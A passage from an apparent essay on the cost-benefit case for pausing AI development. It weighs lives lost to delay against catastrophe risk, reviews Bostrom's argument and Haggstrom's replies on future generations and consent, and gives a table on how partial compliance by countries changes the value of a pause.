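That bar is too high for a short delay, though. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.76% of the world's population, less than a third of the rate in the model, because most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. With the actual death rate, the required cut falls to about 1.1 percentage points. If the risk is 20% and safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the reference pause would pass this second test but fail the first.

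Others besides Bostrom have found that large risks can be worth taking. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Jones found in earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, fairly large risks can be worth accepting. The disagreement is about whether AI would soon extend life by centuries or only bring better medicines somewhat earlier.

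### The replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper ignores future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a two-year delay would hardly affect them. Giving them even a small fraction of the weight given to living people would justify a much longer wait.

Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. His point about consent seems to me the strongest reply because, unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

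Another critic, in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he is working out what one moral view implies and wouldn't endorse that view as the whole truth. He adds that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

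His paper also recommends no particular policy. It supports a short, well-timed pause in many scenarios and warns mainly against pauses that come too early, never end or push research into secret programmes.

### How partial compliance changes the sum

When some developers keep going, the cost of a pause usually falls by less than its benefit. Suppose the United States stops alone and Chinese models provide half of the improvement Americans would otherwise miss. The lost income falls from $1.26 trillion to about $710 billion, or $2,000 a person. But if only a tenth of the safety benefit remains, the pause costs much more for each unit of risk avoided. The table uses invented figures for the share of the benefit that remains, and its costs exclude health.

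| Who stops | Cost per American | Share of the benefit that survives | Cut that full compliance would need to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $3,600 | 100% | 0.036 points |
| Most countries | $3,600 | 50% | 0.072 points |
| The United States alone | $2,000 | 10% | 0.2 points |
| The United States alone, and a less careful rival takes the lead | $2,000 | Less than zero | No cut is enough |

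The last row matters most. A reduced benefit can still justify the cost if the benefit was large to begin with, but a pause that lets a more reckless developer take the lead is harmful even if it costs nothing.

A pause by a single company costs society little and, in Gan's model of the race, still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. It can therefore be worthwhile for the public even though the company's shareholders would lose too much to choose it.

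An agreement that collapses halfway is also a bad bargain. In Gan's example of two rival countries, voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months. If the reference pause ended then, its members would already have incurred most of the loss in output, and they would resume racing with a large stock of unused chips and no agreed limit on how fast to use them.
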